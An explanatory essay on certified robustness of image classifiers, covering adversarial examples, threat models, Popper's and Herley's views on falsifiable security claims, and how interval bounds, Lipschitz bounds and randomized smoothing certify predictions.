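# Can certified robustness be refuted? Threat models, falsifiability and unrealistic attackers

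## Adversarial inputs, threat models and falsifiability

Certified robustness is a property that researchers prove about machine-learning models, most often image classifiers. The proof, or certificate, establishes that a model's output stays the same under any change to an input within a set that the proof defines. Interest in such proofs grew out of the study of adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker designs to make a model err. These matter wherever someone gains from a model's mistakes, as a spammer does when a filter misses spam. Researchers disagree about whether a certificate makes a system secure, and part of the disagreement is about what could count as evidence against it.

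The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered the photograph with a pattern too faint for a viewer to notice. The image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the images.

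The pattern looks like static, but it comes from a calculation. Training a network relies on a cost function, which measures how wrong the network's answer is, and calculus gives, for every colour value in the picture, the direction of change that raises the cost. The fast gradient sign method moves every value by the same small amount ε (epsilon) in that direction:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters, J the loss and η the pattern added to the picture. For the panda, ε was 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's internal scale corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

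Goodfellow and his co-authors explained why such a small change has such a large effect using a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If each of n values is moved by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum increases by εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. The effect therefore grows with the number of values, even though each moves by only ε. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with m at 0.01 and ε at 0.007 the sum increases by about 10.5. Random noise of the same strength has very little effect because its positive and negative contributions cancel on average. Goodfellow and his co-authors hypothesised that deep networks behave linearly enough to share this weakness.

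Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) insist in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that an input is adversarial if an attacker designed it to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles some innocent original. Under this broader definition, an attacker's changes don't have to be faint, though a reader of the research literature could easily think they do.

### The parts of a threat model

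A claim about how well a classifier resists attack has to specify the attack. A threat model does this by stating the assumptions made about an attacker's goals, knowledge, abilities and limits. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, treats attack success rates as meaningless without a threat model and warns against comparing rates across different ones.

An attacker's goal can be untargeted, where any wrong label will do, or targeted, where the model must output a specific wrong label. Sometimes only one direction of error matters. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the defender of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless.

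Threat models differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows it completely, including the parameters that the fast gradient sign method needs. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs, perhaps only a limited number of times. Carlini and colleagues defend the white-box assumption, which may look overgenerous, with Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography under which the defender may keep a small, replaceable secret such as a key but should assume that the enemy knows the method. An attack designed with knowledge of the particular defence is called an adaptive attack. Not knowing the model is also less of an obstacle than it sounds, since NIST (2025), the American standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

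The attacker's starting point and the permitted changes should be considered together. Under the strictest rules that Gilmer and colleagues describe, the attacker receives a randomly drawn input and may change it only in ways that no human could detect. A looser rule allows visible changes that preserve the content, so a picture of a particular person must still clearly show that person. Other rules set no starting point. Depending on the rule, the attacker may submit any input that looks unsuspicious, any input that carries a required payload, such as a program that still does its damage, or any input at all. The starting point matters because it can limit the attacker's options. A spammer who has to get one particular message through the filter, for example, has far fewer options than one who will settle for any message that gets through.

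Where there is a starting point, the modified versions that a robustness claim covers form its perturbation set.

### Distances and norm balls

Researchers use a distance in place of "changes that no human could detect" because they can't state a theorem in terms of that phrase. Most work uses one of two distances.

An ordinary digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose an attacker changes three pixels in a grey image, which has one value per pixel, by +3, −4 and +12 levels. The l₂ distance between the old and new images is the straight-line distance, √(3² + 4² + 12²) = 13 levels, or about 0.051 on the 0-to-1 scale. The l∞ ("l-infinity") distance is the largest single change, which is 12 levels, or about 0.047.

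A norm ball contains every input within a fixed distance ε of the original x, under whichever distance p the researcher has chosen:

B_p(x, ε) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖_p ≤ ε }

The usual sizes come from benchmarks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 186 defended models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures, the leaderboard uses an l∞ ball with ε = 8/255 and an l₂ ball with ε = 0.5. The l∞ limit lets the attacker raise or lower every colour value by up to 8 of the 255 steps, about 3% of the range, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Some papers write the same limit as a decimal, such as 0.031 in *Auto-ART* (2026).

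These two balls overlap, but neither contains the other. Making the three changes above to a CIFAR-10 picture puts it outside the l∞ ball, since 12 is more than 8, but well inside the l₂ ball. Changing all 3,072 colour values by 8 levels each keeps the picture just within the l∞ limit, but gives an l₂ distance of (8/255) × √3072, or about 1.74, more than three times the l₂ limit. A model can therefore be robust in one ball and fail in the other, so a claim that it is "robust to small changes" is incomplete unless it specifies the distance and the radius.

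### Why researchers turned to proofs

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's l∞ data labels 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly. It labels 75.28% correctly when AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attack methods, searches the ball of radius 8/255 around each picture. The true share of pictures with no adversarial example in that ball cannot be higher than 75.28% and may well be lower, because a fifth method could find examples that these four missed.

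The ball around a single CIFAR-10 picture contains up to 17 to the power 3,072 distinct digital images, a number with 3,780 digits, so checking them all is infeasible. Random sampling hardly helps either. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails one time in a billion, so a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault.

Researchers tested defences against existing attacks, and the defences kept failing against new ones. Alongside their attack, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a defence called adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. It cut a network's error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9% on handwritten digits. But that test used the fast gradient sign method, the same attack that had generated the training examples. Other researchers replaced its single step with many small ones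 within the same ε, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes as superior. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) recounts how a new defence, defensive distillation, countered the multi-step attacks but was then defeated by attacks itself. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues wrote that critics had quickly shown most published defences to be incorrect.

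Surviving known attacks is such poor evidence of robustness because of a recurring fault in defences. Some distort the gradient that attacks like Goodfellow's follow. The attack then fails even though the adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker who knows about the distortion can find them another way. Adversarial training has lasted, in stronger forms, and the RobustBench models depend on it, but their scores still measure robustness only against the attacks that people thought to run.

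A certificate is an attempt to escape this cycle. It covers every input in the perturbation set, whatever method an attacker uses to find one. Researchers obtain it either by bounding the network's outputs across the whole set or by statistical analysis of its outputs on many noisy copies of the input. The statistical proof holds with a stated confidence below 100%.

### Refuting a general claim

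"No image in this ball changes the label" is a general claim. Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, examined how such claims relate to evidence in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. His criterion is that a statement belongs to empirical science only if experience could refute it. "It will rain here tomorrow" meets this criterion, but "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" does not, because no weather could refute it. Popper meant the criterion to separate empirical statements from other meaningful ones, so a statement that fails it may still be true or useful.

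The criterion rests on an asymmetry between proof and refutation. No number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, but one black swan is enough to show that they are not. The 75.28% above is in effect a count of white swans. A single image inside the ball with a changed label would refute the claim of robustness for that picture. Refutation is less clear-cut in practice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, because people first have to accept that the counter-instance is genuine and not a measurement error. Here, that means checking that the image still lies within ε after a computer has rounded its pixel values to whole levels.

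Popper also held that laws of nature tell us more the more they rule out: "the more they prohibit the more they say". A claim of robustness at 8/255 rules out more than a claim at 2/255, so it runs a greater risk of refutation. Without a threat model, a claim rules out nothing definite. Carlini and colleagues observe that defences proposed without one tend to be either unfalsifiable or trivially falsifiable. An attacker with no limits could "refute" any defence by swapping the panda for a photograph of a real gibbon or tampering with the network's parameters. A defender who never fixed the limits could dismiss each successful attack afterwards as outside them. Popper conceded that one can always rescue a theory by changing a definition, so he made refusing such rescues part of scientific method.

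### Deduction and observation

A certificate is a piece of mathematics, and by Popper's criterion mathematics is not empirical science. Herley and van Oorschot base their criticism of security research on this point in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*. Deduction draws out what is already in its premises and adds no facts about the world. Pythagoras' theorem follows from Euclid's axioms, and no measurement could contradict it. Only observation can show whether a piece of mathematics fits some part of the world. For example, a navigator who finds that the angles of a huge triangle on the sea add up to more than 180 degrees has learned that the surface of the sea is not a Euclidean plane, but has not refuted Euclid's geometry.

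This problem has arisen before in computer security. Cryptographers proved that a variant of SSH, a protocol for secure remote connections, was secure, but other researchers later attacked it successfully. They sent small pieces of encrypted text and recovered information from differences in how the receiving system responded. The theorem was still true of the system it described but, as Herley and van Oorschot recount, the proof's security model left out the different ways in which real implementations report errors.

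A successful attack on a certified classifier can count against different claims, depending on whether the altered image lies inside the perturbation set that the certificate covers. The certificate's premises describe a mathematical function and a set of perturbations around an input. The deployed classifier is a program that computes with rounded numbers, and its attackers may exceed the certified bound, such as 8/255. If an altered image inside the set changes the classifier's answer, the proof may contain a mistake, or the program may not compute the function that the proof is about. If the image lies outside the set, the attack does not contradict the theorem, though it may show that someone was wrong about what attackers would do.

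## Which security claims an observation can refute

Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that experience can't correct a large class of security claims, even though claims about what attackers will do are claims about the world. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, writes mostly about passwords and other everyday defences, but his argument needs only a few premises and covers any claim that some measure is necessary for security.

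Herley starts from the fact that people can see that a system has failed but can't see that it never will. Dusko Pavlovic had made this point a year earlier in *Towards a Science of Trust* (2015), concluding that every security claim has a lifetime. Herley asks how this asymmetry affects advice of the form "you must do X to be secure".

### A set with no observable members

Let x be whatever protects an asset, such as the password on a bank account or the software on a computer. Herley sorts every possible x by what will happen to the asset:

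Y = { x : no bad outcome will occur }

Y contains only things that will never let a bad outcome through. Herley leaves "bad outcome" undefined and assumes only that people recognise one when it happens. If a thief guesses a password and empties the account, the password was not in Y. A password that nobody has guessed yet may be in Y, or a thief may still guess it later. Herley calls a set untestable when nobody can ever observe that something belongs to it. Y is untestable because membership depends on a future with no end date.

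His first claim is that the event can confirm a single prediction, but nothing can refute it unless it names a period. "Someone will guess this six-character password" may still come true even if nobody has guessed it after ten years.

The second claim is that no observation can refute a statement that some condition is necessary for security. One break-in through a guessed eight-character password refutes the claim that eight characters are sufficient, meaning that every password of at least that length is secure. If eight characters are necessary, every shorter password is insecure. Refuting that would require a shorter password known to be secure, and nobody can observe that anything is secure. Herley mentions that he had used a password of six lower-case letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't refute the rule, because a thief could still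 guess the password later.

Assuming that some things belong to Y doesn't help the critic. Suppose everyone agrees that random passwords of more than 40 characters are safe from guessing. They all satisfy the eight-character rule, so none of them can be the short but secure password the critic needs.

Proof doesn't help the rule's defender either. Deduction adds nothing to its premises, so a proof that X is necessary for security must start from a premise about what all secure things have in common. A company could define a secure password as one longer than six characters, but it would not follow that employees who comply will suffer fewer break-ins than those who don't.

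Herley's third claim is that nothing can refute the claim that a sufficient condition for security is also necessary. It is easy to mistake one for the other because the same evidence seems to support both. Break-ins at accounts with short passwords, for example, are consistent with the view that long passwords are sufficient and with the view that they are necessary. In the slides of a lecture on the argument, *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), Herley identifies the mistake as the fallacy of denying the antecedent. Even if everyone who defends against an attack is safe from it, people who don't defend against it may also be safe, because they may never be attacked.

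### A hundred passwords

Each of a security department's rules may be sufficient against one kind of attack. Mistaking one of them for a necessary condition may do little harm. But if the department treats them all as necessary, it accepts only what satisfies every rule at once, which may be impossible.

Herley's example uses two standard rules, that passwords should be random and strong and that nobody should use the same one twice. Suppose a user has 100 accounts and each password has a strength of 40 bits, which means that an attacker faces 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, equally likely possibilities. The passwords themselves come to 100 × 40 = 4,000 bits. The user must also remember which password belongs to which account. There are 100! (100 × 99 × 98 and so on down to 1) ways to match them up, which adds log₂(100!), or about 525 bits:

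N · log₂(S) + log₂(N!) = 4,000 + 525 = 4,525 bits

Here N is the number of accounts and S the number of possible passwords. Memorising 4,525 random bits is equivalent to memorising the first 1,362 places of π. Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot give this example in *Password Portfolios and the Finite-Effort User* and describe the task as impossible. It is impossible only for someone relying on memory. A user who writes the passwords down doesn't have to memorise them, but breaks another standard rule, which forbids writing passwords down.

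Each rule blocks a real attack. Thieves who steal passwords from one site try them on others, and a user who never repeats a password is safe from that. In the slides, Herley accepts all this but says it doesn't follow that nobody should repeat a password.

He expects defences to accumulate because a new attack can justify adding a measure, but no observation can justify removing one. A rule can therefore remain in force after the reason for it is gone. One example is the rule that users must change their passwords regularly. The slides quote the computer scientist Eugene Spafford, who traced it to contractors of the US Department of Defense. As best he could find, they had estimated that their mainframe would need several months to try all possible passwords.

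Dekker's inaugural lecture at the University of Amsterdam, *Uncertainty in security* (2025), extends the argument to whole organisations. By Dekker's count, the cybersecurity framework published by NIST grew from 400 controls in its first version to about 1,200 in its latest. He says the framework also expanded to cover recovery from attacks and the management of security, so the growth doesn't measure waste. But surplus defences can themselves cause harm. Dekker recalls that in 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million computers.

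Unnecessary security measures matter more when users have to keep following them. Herley contrasts password rules with Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a method by which two parties agree on a secret key over an open line. If engineers wrongly believed that no simpler method would do, most of the extra work would be in analysing and building it once, whereas users must keep following password rules for as long as they have accounts. Herley also cites a survey in which 231 security experts differed widely over the importance of common recommendations, so users can't easily decide which rules to drop.

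The claim that nothing can argue a measure out is too strong as a description of what happens. Herley and van Oorschot themselves report an experiment by Zhang, Monrose and Reiter on mandatory password changes. Many of the new passwords were easy to guess from the old ones, so the measure did not do what its supporters had assumed. The experiment could not prove that regular changes are unnecessary, but it removed a reason for requiring them. Herley said in an interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (2017), that it had taken decades to figure out that the advice on passwords was wrong, but people did so by testing the specific assumptions behind it.

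### Design goals, possible harm and improvement

One definition of security that Herley considers, because it might avoid the problem, calls a system secure when it meets a list of design goals. Inspectors can test whether a system meets the goals, but users care whether meeting them prevents harm. A successful attack on a system that meets every goal refutes the claim that the goals are sufficient, but nothing refutes the claim that they are necessary. Engineers who respond to such an attack by adding a goal concede that meeting the list was never the real aim. A robustness certificate is a design goal in this sense, because anyone can check the proof without learning whether the certificate keeps attackers out.

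Another approach is to call a system secure only if a bad outcome *cannot* happen. These systems form a subset of Y, because an outcome that cannot happen will not happen. But observation can't show that an outcome is impossible, so membership in the subset is as untestable as membership in Y. Examining a subset of Y also can't establish what all members of Y have in common, which a necessity claim requires.

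Some writers assume that attackers will do whatever they can do. Pfleeger and Pfleeger write in their textbook that attackers "can (and will) use any means they can". The usual justification is that many attacks on computers cost almost nothing. But plenty of possible attacks don't happen, and the prediction that they eventually will has no deadline, so no observation can refute it. The weaker warning that a bad outcome *can* happen without X can't be refuted either, because it is empty and means only that whatever X doesn't prevent remains possible.

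A more modest claim is that X improves security. An obvious test is to compare people who use X with people who don't. If the users suffer less fraud, the comparison supports the claim, and if they suffer more, it counts against it. But if the groups fare equally well, Herley finds three reasons why a supporter of X need not abandon the claim.

- The measure may be a backup. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats fare equally well until a ship sinks.
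- Attackers adapt. They may not have discovered the weakness that X removes, or they may have a cheaper route. Watching someone type a password, for instance, can cost far more than guessing it.
- The attack may be too rare to show up. If it hits one user in a million each year, a measure that halves the risk would lower the expected number of victims among a million users from one to a half, and chance would hide the difference.

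Any of these may be true in a particular case, but a supporter who can always fall back on one of them has made a claim that no result could count against. Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot, for example, observe in an article on how enterprises defend password-protected networks that companies with stringent password rules "appear to suffer the same fate" as companies without them. A supporter of the rules could answer that the strict companies attract more determined attackers, or that the rules will help in the next big breach.

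One could also define security as the number of guesses a password withstands. Cracking software can then test whether longer passwords are more secure, but the result is evidence about break-ins only if attackers guess passwords.

### What attackers can't do and what they can

A proof of security has to start from assumptions about attackers, which Herley divides into two kinds. A limit assumption holds that attackers cannot or will not do something, such as complete a particular calculation in a feasible time. A capability assumption holds that they can or will do something, such as obtain the file in which a website stores its scrambled passwords. Observing a successful attack can show that a limit assumption is wrong, but Herley argues that no observation can show that a capability assumption is wrong.

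Whether an observation can refute a security claim depends on the claim's logical form. The claim that no attacker can do something is general, like the claim that all swans are white, so one counterexample refutes it. Observations can't prove it, though, and Herley and van Oorschot note that nobody can verify an assumption about what attackers cannot do. One demonstration proves the claim that some attacker can do it, but a hundred failed attempts don't refute that claim, because someone more skilled might succeed.

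Limit assumptions support claims that a defense is sufficient. For example, if no attacker can make more than 10¹⁴ guesses, a password that withstands 10¹⁴ guesses is enough. Capability assumptions support claims that a defense is necessary. If some attacker will make 10¹⁴ guesses, any weaker password will fail. A defender who underestimates attackers gets attacked and may learn from it, but one who overestimates them adds unnecessary protection and sees no successful attacks, just as they would if the protection were needed and worked.

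*Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) describes a limit assumption that an attack exposed. Researchers had written a 200,000-line proof that seL4, the 8,700-line core of an operating system, keeps programs from reading one another's secrets. Spectre, an attack that appeared a few years later, exploits the way processors save time by working ahead on instructions they may not need. This work causes small timing differences that depend on secret data, and an attacker who measures them can infer the secret. The proof had not covered timing, so its guarantee of secrecy had in effect depended on attackers not exploiting timing.

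Böhme concludes that researchers should develop security claims through counterexamples. They should find an attack that succeeds despite the existing protection, change both the system and the method of analysis to account for it, and look for the next attack. This procedure corrects limit assumptions well, but it would not correct a mistaken capability assumption because it has no step for removing a protection against something that attackers can't or won't do.

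Herley's distinction is less clear in practice than in logic, because an attack exposes a limit assumption only if somebody notices the attack. In another of Böhme's examples, Google introduced an image editor for Android in 2018 that marked part of a picture as cropped without deleting it. Someone who cropped a credit card number out of a photograph could still send the number with the file. Security researchers discovered the fault in 2023. The assumption that recipients couldn't recover the cropped part had been false for five years, and nothing users experienced had revealed this. Herley assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it occurs. That is reasonable for an emptied bank account but much less so for copied information, since the owner still has the original.

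Even an attack that everyone notices may not show which assumption failed. A thief who breaks into an account protected by a random 40-character password may have used a keylogger, a program that records what the owner types. The break-in refutes the claim that the password protects the account from everything, but not the claim that the password is safe from guessing. To test the narrower claim, investigators have to find out how the thief got in.

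Capability assumptions can fail a test if they are specific enough. Herley's first claim makes an exception for predictions that name a period. Suppose someone predicts that a particular team, given the password file and one ordinary graphics card, will recover half of the passwords within thirty days. If the team tries and falls short, the prediction was wrong. Its failure doesn't refute the vaguer assumption that somebody could do it, but a defender who wants money for a costly measure can reasonably be expected to say which attacker the measure is for. The trial tests only ability. Finding out whether real attackers would go to the trouble requires a record of their behaviour over a stated period.

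Necessity claims also become refutable when they include a date. "Thieves will break into any account with a six-letter password within fifteen years" is false if Herley's retailer account really was untouched. Sometimes the asset itself sets the date. A password protecting the ending of a film is needed only until the film opens, so if the ending stayed secret until then, the password belonged to Y for as long as it mattered. Herley's result therefore applies to claims with no date or no stated conditions. Such claims are common, and he found no testable claim with supporting evidence behind any of the usual password recommendations.

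### Stating conditions and outcomes

Herley's remedy is to replace "X improves security" with a claim about observable outcomes under stated conditions:

Outcome(with X | conditions) is better than Outcome(without X | conditions)

An observation can refute a security claim only if equal outcomes with and without the measure would show the claim to be wrong. The threat therefore has to occur. A claim about lifeboats should compare ships that sink, and a claim about a measure against password guessing should concern accounts whose attackers do guess. The study should also have enough users and run long enough to reveal the promised difference.

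An observation can't refute a security claim whose conditions are vague. If a measure helps against "a sufficiently motivated attacker", its supporters can explain any disappointing result by saying that the attackers weren't motivated enough. Softer wording also leaves nothing for evidence to support or contradict. Herley points out that the US government's computer emergency team calls its password recommendations "tips" and that OWASP, a web security organisation, calls its own "best practices". In the 2017 interview he suggests that people try to describe the evidence that would convince them that they were wrong.

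The drawback of a conditional claim is that it leaves open how often its conditions hold. For common attacks, defenders can get that frequency from records. A defender who prepares for an attack that nobody has yet carried out has to rely on a judgement about what attackers will do. Stating the conditions at least shows where the defender is relying on that judgement.

### Is falsification out of date?

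Spring, Moore and Pym (2017) make the most direct objection to this way of thinking in *Practicing a Science of Security*. They criticize a survey in which Herley and van Oorschot complain that security researchers rely on unfalsifiable claims and rarely try to refute their own beliefs. If falsifiability is the wrong standard, though, the objection may also apply to Herley's earlier argument from 2016.

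Spring and colleagues trace the standard to logical empiricism, a movement that began in Vienna between the world wars and tried to connect observation to general knowledge through formal logic. Popper had proposed falsification as a more limited goal than verification. In 1962 the historian Thomas Kuhn challenged even that, arguing that scientists work from model examples rather than sets of logical statements. By 1970, according to Spring and colleagues, criticism had changed the movement beyond recognition. Spring writes on the blog Bentham's Gaze that the usual complaints about security research amount to the objection that it isn't physics.

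They also object that falsification gives researchers little practical help. Popper explained how an observation bears on a statement but not how to design a reliable observation, which is usually harder. Most useful claims in biology or sociology lack the strict logical form that would let a single contrary case refute them. Scientists infer even the melting point of lead, 327°C, statistically from many imperfect thermometer readings, so one odd reading does not refute it.

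They recommend replacing falsification with structured observation, which includes experiments, case studies and natural experiments, and with explanation by mechanism, which means working out how the parts of a system interact to produce what people observe. Research on passwords already works this way. Researchers have used interviews to learn how people think about passwords, and leaked files to measure how often people reuse them. In one study that Herley co-authored, a password-strength meter led people to choose better passwords in the laboratory but had no discernible effect in a field trial with low-value accounts.

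This criticism weakens some of Herley's claims. Evidence can make a claim implausible without strictly refuting it. Knowing how a keylogger works is enough to conclude that longer passwords won't stop one, and a field trial that shows no effect is a reason to spend the money elsewhere. Herley's statement that no later evidence can reveal that a measure was accepted by mistake is true only if "reveal" means "refute by logic alone".

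Herley's central argument still holds, because it doesn't depend on a theory of what science is. It relies on the definition of Y, the fact that nobody can observe an open-ended future, and elementary reasoning about sets. Herley says "we need not take a side" on whether falsifiability separates science from non-science. His concern is practical, since if nothing could count against a claim, the people who rely on it cannot find out that it is wrong.

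The argument also holds under the philosopher Deborah Mayo's newer account of severe testing, which doesn't require decisive refutations. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies this account to prediction software. Under it, a claim gains credibility by passing a test that would probably have exposed a flaw if there were one. An undated necessity claim can't gain credibility this way, because a break-in at an unprotected account and another year without a break-in both fit the claim, so neither was likely to expose a mistake.

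The two sides are closer in practice than their philosophies suggest. Spring and colleagues endorse many of the survey's recommendations, including the advice to state claims explicitly. But they ask what there is to refute in security, since who may have access to what is a policy decision. No observation can refute a decision, but anyone who defends a policy by saying it will reduce break-ins has made a prediction that observation can refute.

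## What a robustness certificate asserts

Researchers can obtain a certificate by bounding the network's outputs or by sampling them on noisy copies of the input, and the method they use partly determines what a counterexample to the certificate refutes.

### Bounding a network's outputs

Interval bound propagation replaces each number in a network's calculation with a range. Suppose a single neuron computes z = 2a − b from two inputs, and the classifier answers "yes" when z is positive. At a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, z is 0.9. An attacker who may change each input by up to ε = 0.1 can put a anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7 and b anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4. The smallest z combines the smallest a with the largest b, and the largest z does the reverse:

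lowest z = 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6

highest z = 2 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 1.2

Since z stays positive throughout, no attacker within these limits can change the answer.

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), which credits the method to Gowal and colleagues, gives the rule for a whole layer. If the layer multiplies its inputs x by a matrix of weights W, the ranges of its outputs are centred on Wx and extend by |W|ε to either side, where |W| is W without its minus signs. For the neuron above, that gives 0.9 plus or minus 0.3. These ranges become the inputs to the next layer, and so on up to the class scores. In its tests, *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) counts a picture as certified only if the lower bound on the correct class's margin over every other class is above zero.

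The ranges always contain the true outputs, but they can be too wide. Suppose the next layer subtracts a from z. The true result is a − b, which is always positive, between 0.1 and 0.5. But interval arithmetic uses only the two ranges, 0.6 to 1.2 for z and 0.5 to 0.7 for a, and gives −0.1 to 0.7. The lower end comes from subtracting a = 0.7 from z = 0.6, but z is 0.6 only when a is 0.5. The method therefore fails to certify an answer that no attacker could change.

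More elaborate programs can find the exact minimum, but in the worst case their running time grows exponentially. Researchers therefore train networks to be easy to certify. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, started with an adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-10 at an l∞ radius of 2/255, it labelled 72.41% of pictures correctly under AutoAttack, but their verifier couldn't certify any of the first ten pictures within a 1,000-second limit. They then trained a second network of the same design to imitate the first while keeping its intervals narrow. The verifier certified 65.08% of pictures for the second network, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 79.21%, compared with 88.67% for the first.

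The second network kept 68.39% accuracy under AutoAttack, so the share of pictures on which it is truly robust must be between 65.08% and 68.39%. For the first network, that share could be almost anything below 72.41%. The verifier couldn't settle the question in time, so the missing certificates don't show that the network was weak.

A Lipschitz bound, another way to limit the outputs, is a number K such that moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most K × d. A score f(x) therefore can't change sign within a radius of |f(x)|/K. For the neuron above and the l₂ distance, K is √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24, so the score of 0.9 gives a radius of about 0.40. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that such a certificate takes only one run of the network. Finding a small enough K is difficult. Multiplying the bounds of all the layers gives a valid K for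 the network, but Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) warn in *LipNeXt* that this product can be far too large. They therefore build every layer to have a K of 1.

### Voting on noisy copies

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier, g, out of an existing one, f. The answer of g is the label that f would give most often if someone added fresh random noise to the picture again and again. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, separately for each colour value. If f gives the top label to noisy copies with a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, the answer of g stays the same within an l₂ radius of

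R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. On a bell curve, 90% of the probability lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this result in 2019. It holds because the noisy copies of a picture overlap heavily with the noisy copies of a slightly altered version, so f must assign each label at similar rates in both groups. If an attacker moves the picture by a distance r, the top label's probability can't fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). In the example, a move of 0.3 leaves that probability at 75% or more. At 0.64 the guaranteed minimum falls to 50%, and beyond that another label could become the most likely.

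Nobody can calculate the top label's exact probability for a neural network, so researchers estimate it by sampling. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses 10,000 noisy copies of each picture. A separate small batch usually picks the label first, and the large batch then gives a lower bound on its probability. The probability that this bound is too high is at most α, which researchers usually set at 0.001. If the network assigns the label to about 9,100 of the 10,000 copies, the bound is about 0.90. If the bound is not above 0.5, the system abstains.

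Even a unanimous vote gives a bound of only 0.9993, or about 3.2 standard deviations, so no picture can be certified at a radius above 0.8 when σ is 0.25, or above 1.6 when σ is 0.5. More noise raises this limit but makes the pictures harder to recognise. When Sun and his co-authors tested an existing model on CIFAR-10, raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 increased the share of pictures certified at a radius of 1.0 from zero to 28.58%, but cut accuracy at radius zero from 86.61% to 73.49%.

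Smoothing treats f as a black box, so the theorem holds for any classifier, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains. But the radii are useful only if f classifies noisy pictures well. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that standard smoothing certified 41.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures at a radius of 0.5 when f had been trained on noisy pictures and 0.8% when it had not. The voting also takes a lot of computation. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 pictures from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with up to 100,000 noisy copies each takes over 1,500 hours of graphics-processor time.

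The certificate belongs to g, not to f. An attacker who finds a picture that fools f without noise hasn't contradicted it.

### How much current methods certify

Researchers compare methods by certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a model labels correctly and that have a certificate at a given radius. The table shows the best results of 2025 and 2026 for standard forms of these certificates, plus one older result that is still unbeaten in its comparison. The smoothing results come from two 2025 papers. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* trains a network to treat different noisy versions of a picture alike, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* removes most of the noise before passing the picture to f.

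| Pictures | Distance and radius | Certified accuracy | Certificate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l∞, 2/255 | 65.08% | deterministic | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | l∞, 8/255 | 40.39% | deterministic | SortNet, an older design, in the comparison by Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | l₂, 36/255 (0.14) | 81.7% | deterministic | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | l₂, 108/255 (0.42) | 55.8% | deterministic | Hu and colleagues |
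| CIFAR-10 | l₂, 0.5 | 61.4% | 99.9% confidence | *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* |
| CIFAR-10 | l₂, 1.0 | 39.2% | 99.9% confidence | *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* |
| ImageNet | l₂, 36/255 (0.14) | 41.2% | deterministic | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | l₂, 0.5 | 74% | 99.9% confidence | *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* |
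| ImageNet | l₂, 0.5 | 64.0% | 99.9% confidence | *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* |
| ImageNet | l₂, 1.0 | 64% | 99.9% confidence | *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* |
| ImageNet | l₂, 1.0 | 51.2% | 99.9% confidence | *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* |
| ImageNet | l₂, 1.0 | 22.4% | deterministic | Hu and colleagues |

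The 74% and the 64% beneath it come from only 100 test images, so chance could shift them by about nine points either way. The other smoothing results use 500. Even so, on ImageNet at a radius of 1.0, smoothing certifies more than twice as many images as the best deterministic method, so requiring certainty there still means certifying far fewer images.

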